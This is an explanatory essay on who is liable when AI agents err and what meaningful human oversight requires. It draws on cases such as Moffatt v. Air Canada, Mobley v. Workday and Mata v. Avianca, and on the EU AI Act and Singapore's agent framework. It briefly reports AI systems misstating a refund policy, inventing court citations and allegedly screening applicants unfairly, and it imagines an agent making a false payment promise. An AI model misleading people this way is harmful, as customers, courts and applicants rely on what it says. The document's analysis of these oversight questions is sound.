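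*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is an Amazon team's account of using an agent to investigate alarms in the service behind Kiro. After an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent wrote a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended action in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Almost 97% of the agent's tool calls only read information, so it had few chances to do damage. The engineer is clearly responsible for the decision. But if the agent missed a cause and the diagnosis gave no sign of it, it would be unfair to expect the engineer to discover that in the middle of the night.

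After an incident, reviewers should establish what the approver could see, how long she had and what would have happened if she had refused. They should also find out how many similar requests she had approved before and how many of those should have been refused. To limit hindsight bias, the company can show the same request to several colleagues, mixed in with sound ones, without telling them what happened. If most of them approve it too, the company should change the check before it considers disciplining anyone. Amazon says it reviews incidents through a "Correction of Error" process regardless of their effect on customers, a practice that also lets a company learn from mistakes that happened to do little harm.

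Such a review can still find that someone deserves blame for something they controlled. A clerk is at fault if she had the time and instructions to open a delivery note and recorded that she had opened it, but the log shows she hadn't. A manager is also at fault if he knew that a reviewer had three minutes for each change and kept presenting her signature as a safeguard.

In the coarse filter case, the review should also decide who answers the agent's requests to buy new products. If the request had gone to the paint shop, someone there would have recognised the wrong grade immediately.

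## What the law holds companies and supervisors to

If Marta's company refuses to pay for the coarse filters because its agent chose them by mistake, the supplier will probably win. The law generally treats an AI agent's acts as acts of the company that uses it, even if nobody there saw the order. It is much less certain whether the company could recover its loss from the agent's vendor, or how much checking the law requires of a supervisor.

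### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, such as an employee who buys goods for her employer. An AI agent doesn't qualify, because it can't give legal consent, own money or appear in court as a defendant. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

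An employer can sometimes reject a contract that a human buyer had no authority to make, and the seller may then have a claim against the buyer personally. If the buyer is a program, the seller can only turn to the company. The company can't reject an order for exceeding a spending limit in its own settings that the seller never saw. If the seller had seen the limit, for example in a signed mandate, and still accepted an order above it, the seller's case would be weaker.

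In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for the states, covers contracts that software makes. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and federal law has similar rules. Under Section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The supplier therefore doesn't need to show that anyone approved the order on day 16.

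Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments include the acts of the person's electronic agent. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn from experience and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them. An agent's freedom to decide for itself what "equivalent" means is a poor argument for exempting the company from this rule and making the supplier bear the loss, because the company chose a tool with that freedom.

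Section 10 of the Act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program withdraw from the transaction if the program gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. This protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but not a company whose agent made a bad choice. The company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually helps only if the seller knew about the mistake or had reason to know.

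Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them the next day. The court held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended. That test is harder to apply to an AI agent, since neither its vendor nor its user may have had any particular transaction in mind.

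The UN's trade law commission set out another test in a model law it adopted in 2024. A party can't rely on an action by the other party's automated system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. The test is binding only in countries that adopt the model law. It probably wouldn't help Marta's company, because an order for 40 cartons at €112 would look ordinary to the supplier.

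### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether an airline was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but didn't get the discount.

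Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one part of it against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

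The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and that it had been reasonable to rely on the chatbot. A company can therefore be responsible for its chatbot without being liable for every mistake the chatbot makes. The tribunal didn't explain how much testing would have been enough, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had done any. The airline also never supplied the contract terms it cited in its defence.

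A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this case concerned information rather than an action. But the reasoning extends easily to agents. If Marta's agent falsely promised a supplier that payment would arrive on Friday, the company could hardly argue that only the agent had made the promise.

### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, tests whether a vendor can be liable as well as the company that uses its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

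In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of Mobley's case to proceed. US discrimination law applies to employers and "any agent" of theirs. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday, the company rather than its software, could be such an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants.

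The judge contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's vendor isn't the employer's legal agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose AI agent only fetches a delivery note would be less exposed to liability than one whose AI agent decides whether to pay, although the ruling applies only to discrimination law.

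She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor can be liable as their agent, it seems nobody would be liable. This resembles the responsibility gap Matthias described, but the court could close it by interpreting a statute.

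None of this established that Workday had discriminated, because at that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose.

The case has since grown. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. In June 2026 it also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under that law Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable for theirs. The judge then refused to let Workday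 appeal early on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers configured the tools themselves, that their recruiters decided whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

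Workday's defence depends partly on what the recruiters did. If they read each application and reached their own view, it is hard to argue that they delegated the decision. But if they rejected whoever the software ranked low, the software largely made the decision. A record showing only that a recruiter clicked "reject" can't establish which happened. Logs also matter to both sides in the dispute over who was screened, because applicants can't see which features an employer had switched on.

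### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies from defending themselves by saying that an AI acted on its own. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

If an AI agent that schedules lift maintenance postpones an inspection and a passenger is hurt, California's AB 316 prevents the building's owner from arguing in defense that the agent acted autonomously. The passenger still has to prove her case. The bill leaves in place the existing rule, described in the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

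The owner can still argue that the lift would have failed anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the postponement, or that the maintenance contractor shares the fault. The foreseeability argument may cause trouble, because claiming that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do is close to the defence that the statute bars, yet the statute expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Courts will probably have to distinguish between a surprising kind of harm and an ordinary harm that an agent caused in a surprising way. An owner who lets an agent reschedule inspections can foresee that it may postpone one for too long.

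### Product liability in the European Union

The lift passenger might also claim against the company that made the agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software outside commercial activity.

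The passenger would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if it came from an update under the maker's control.

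Proof is often the hardest part of a case about software, because the maker holds the evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. An agent's trace could be the most important document in such a case.

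The directive's main limit for offices is that it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data outside professional use. A company that loses €4,480 on unsuitable filters therefore gets no compensation under it. Deployers aren't usually liable under the directive unless they have substantially modified the product. National law still governs most other claims, since the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

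### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The AI Act contains Europe's most specific rules on human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. Buying filters and paying invoices aren't on the list, but an agent that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees would normally be covered. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

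*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market or in service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruiting agent launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, although few agents go long without a major update.

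Four articles set out most of what a supervisor and her employer need to know.

**Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and must help the provider (usually the vendor) and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must include who verified each match. It doesn't expressly require a recruiting agent's logs to show who approved a rejection or what the agent had read. Risks would be hard to identify from logs without this information, but nobody has yet tested whether the article requires it.

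**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

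Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a company that has to defend itself. Mobley's lawsuit, filed in 2023, concerned applications going back to 2017.

**Article 26** sets out the deployer's own duties:

- It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
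- If it controls the input data, the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- It must monitor the system, and suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. People must also learn when a system in one of the listed areas makes or assists decisions about them.

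Authorities can fine a company for a breach up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum is lower for smaller companies. The duties apply to the deployer, so an authority would fine the employer, not the recruiter who clicked "approve".

Deployers can also take on the provider's duties unintentionally. Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A personnel department that asks a general office agent to rank applicants could become responsible for the design requirements in Articles 12 and 14.

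Article 4 already covers Marta's agent, because it applies to every provider and deployer. It used to require them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the Omnibus, it has required them to take measures to support that knowledge, which is an easier requirement to meet.

### Would a routine click satisfy Article 14?

Suppose an agent screens job applications. The recruiter sees a name and the line "Does not meet requirements", then clicks to confirm the rejection. She has handled 300 such prompts this week and agreed with nearly all of them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseer to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

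| The overseer must be able to | What this prompt gives her |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Nothing, unless she learns it elsewhere |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing, though training might help |
| Interpret the output correctly | A verdict without the evidence for it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button to refuse the rejection |
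| Intervene or stop the system safely | A pause before one action, but no way to stop the run |

The prompt clearly provides only the fourth. A system that offered no other means of oversight would probably breach Article 14, since a person can't effectively oversee decisions without seeing what they are based on.

The harder case is a recruiter who has a good review screen and doesn't use it. Suppose she has taken a course on automation bias and could open the application, the job requirements and the agent's reasons with one click. The provider can say that it enabled her to do everything on the list. The article's wording supports this, because it mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do. For biometric matches, legislators wanted an actual check, so they required two people to verify and confirm the result.

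Article 26 requires the employer to give the recruiter "support", which could reasonably include enough time. Her training and authority are of little use if she has 20 seconds for each application. The employer also has to monitor how the system operates. If it never reviews a sample of her approvals, it will struggle to show that her oversight works. A course certificate would be weak evidence compared with the share of planted errors she catches, because an overseer who knows about automation bias can still have it.

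European data protection law suggests how authorities might decide. It restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Official guidelines from 2018 advise that a company can't avoid the restriction by adding a token human review, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a contract.

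A regulator that reads the AI Act in the same spirit would give little weight to a supervisor's click on "approve". But the Act sets no minimum error-detection rate or reading time, and a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on both articles, and courts can't rule on these duties until they apply.

### Singapore's framework for agents

The AI Act's oversight rules predate the common use of agents in offices. Singapore published guidance specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first of its kind. The framework covers any company that deploys agents, so it would apply to Marta's purchasing agent as well as to a recruiting agent. It is voluntary and carries no fines.

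The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. Its guidance on accountability is more practical than the AI Act's. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that companies should divide responsibility among their decision makers, product teams and security teams, and cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts with outside parties. They should define the checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, and counter automation bias with regular audits and real-time monitoring. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or user.

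A May 2026 version of the framework added case studies and advice on third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). For the order on day 16, the framework would have led the company to ask who was supervising while Marta was away and whether a new product needed approval. The AI Act contains nothing that specific for a purchasing agent.

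A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law. The framework might still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care can consider what official guidance recommended. Nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give it.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every written filing, and this approval has a legal meaning. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as she knows, the legal arguments have a proper basis. She can't meet this duty by relying on a colleague or a program.

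In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and received court decisions that didn't exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. When the opposing side and the judge couldn't find the decisions, the two lawyers at first stood by them. The judge found that both had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

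*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming case, more closely resembles routine approval. Eight of the nine decisions cited in a filing were invented. The lawyer who had drafted it with AI paid $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case. Two other lawyers had signed the filing without reading it. They hadn't used the AI or known about the errors, but the judge fined them $1,000 each for failing to check it.

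This duty is unusually easy to enforce. A lawyer can look up each citation in a database that doesn't depend on the AI, and a citation to a nonexistent case is indisputably an error. The lawyer might still miss the AI's subtle misreading of a real case. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, *Formal Opinion 512*, accordingly makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task.

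Courts have found hundreds of other filings with invented citations since *Mata*, so the threat of personal sanctions evidently doesn't make every lawyer verify their citations. These lawyers had the access, training and authority to do so. An accounts clerk who can't see the delivery note lacks the access to check a payment, and no general rule makes her personally certify that it is correct.

### Who could be liable for the filters

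The order on day 16 could lead to several claims. The answers below assume that the supplier delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

| Claim | Likely answer | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against the company, for €4,480 | The company has to pay | Largely settled |
| Company against the supplier, to cancel the order | Fails unless the supplier knew or should have known of the mistake | Settled rule, little tested with AI agents |
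| Supplier against Marta or Jonas | Fails, because the contract is with the company | Settled |
| Company against the agent's vendor | Depends on the contract | Largely untested |
| Company against Marta or Jonas | Depends on employment law, which often limits such claims | Settled for ordinary mistakes, untested for supervising agents |
| Authority against the company, under Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Fails, because this agent isn't high-risk | Fairly clear |

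The company would have a stronger claim against the supplier if the supplier's catalogue had wrongly described the coarse filter as suitable for paint shops. The supplier would then have caused the mistake, and it wouldn't matter much whether a person or a program had read the description. The company would need the subordinate agent's trace to prove what the catalogue contained that day.

To recover its losses from the vendor, the company would have to show that the agent didn't perform as the contract promised or that the vendor had been careless. Business software contracts often exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees paid. The vendor could also point out that the instruction was vague and that it had advised customers to review important purchases. The company's best evidence would be a specific promise, such as a statement that the agent would ask before substituting a product.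 *Mobley* helps little because it extends a vendor's liability to job applicants under discrimination law and doesn't concern a customer's losses from a bad purchase.

Marta and Jonas probably won't have to pay for the filters. In Germany, for example, employees owe their employer nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually the full amount only for gross negligence or intent. Marta's unclear instruction looks like slight negligence, or ordinary negligence at worst. No established standard defines how closely a careful employee should watch an agent, so a court would probably look at her training, her workload and the company's own rules. The company would have trouble proving that Jonas neglected a handover, because it never gave him one in writing.

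The stakes would be higher if dust from the paint shop passed through the filters and injured a visitor. She could claim the company had been negligent, and in California it couldn't defend itself by saying the agent chose the filters autonomously. She might also claim against the agent's maker under the EU directive, if a European country's law applied and the maker had released the agent after 9 December 2026. She would have to persuade a court that an agent that buys the wrong grade of filter lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The maker would reply that it had sold a purchasing tool and that the company should have checked what it installed.
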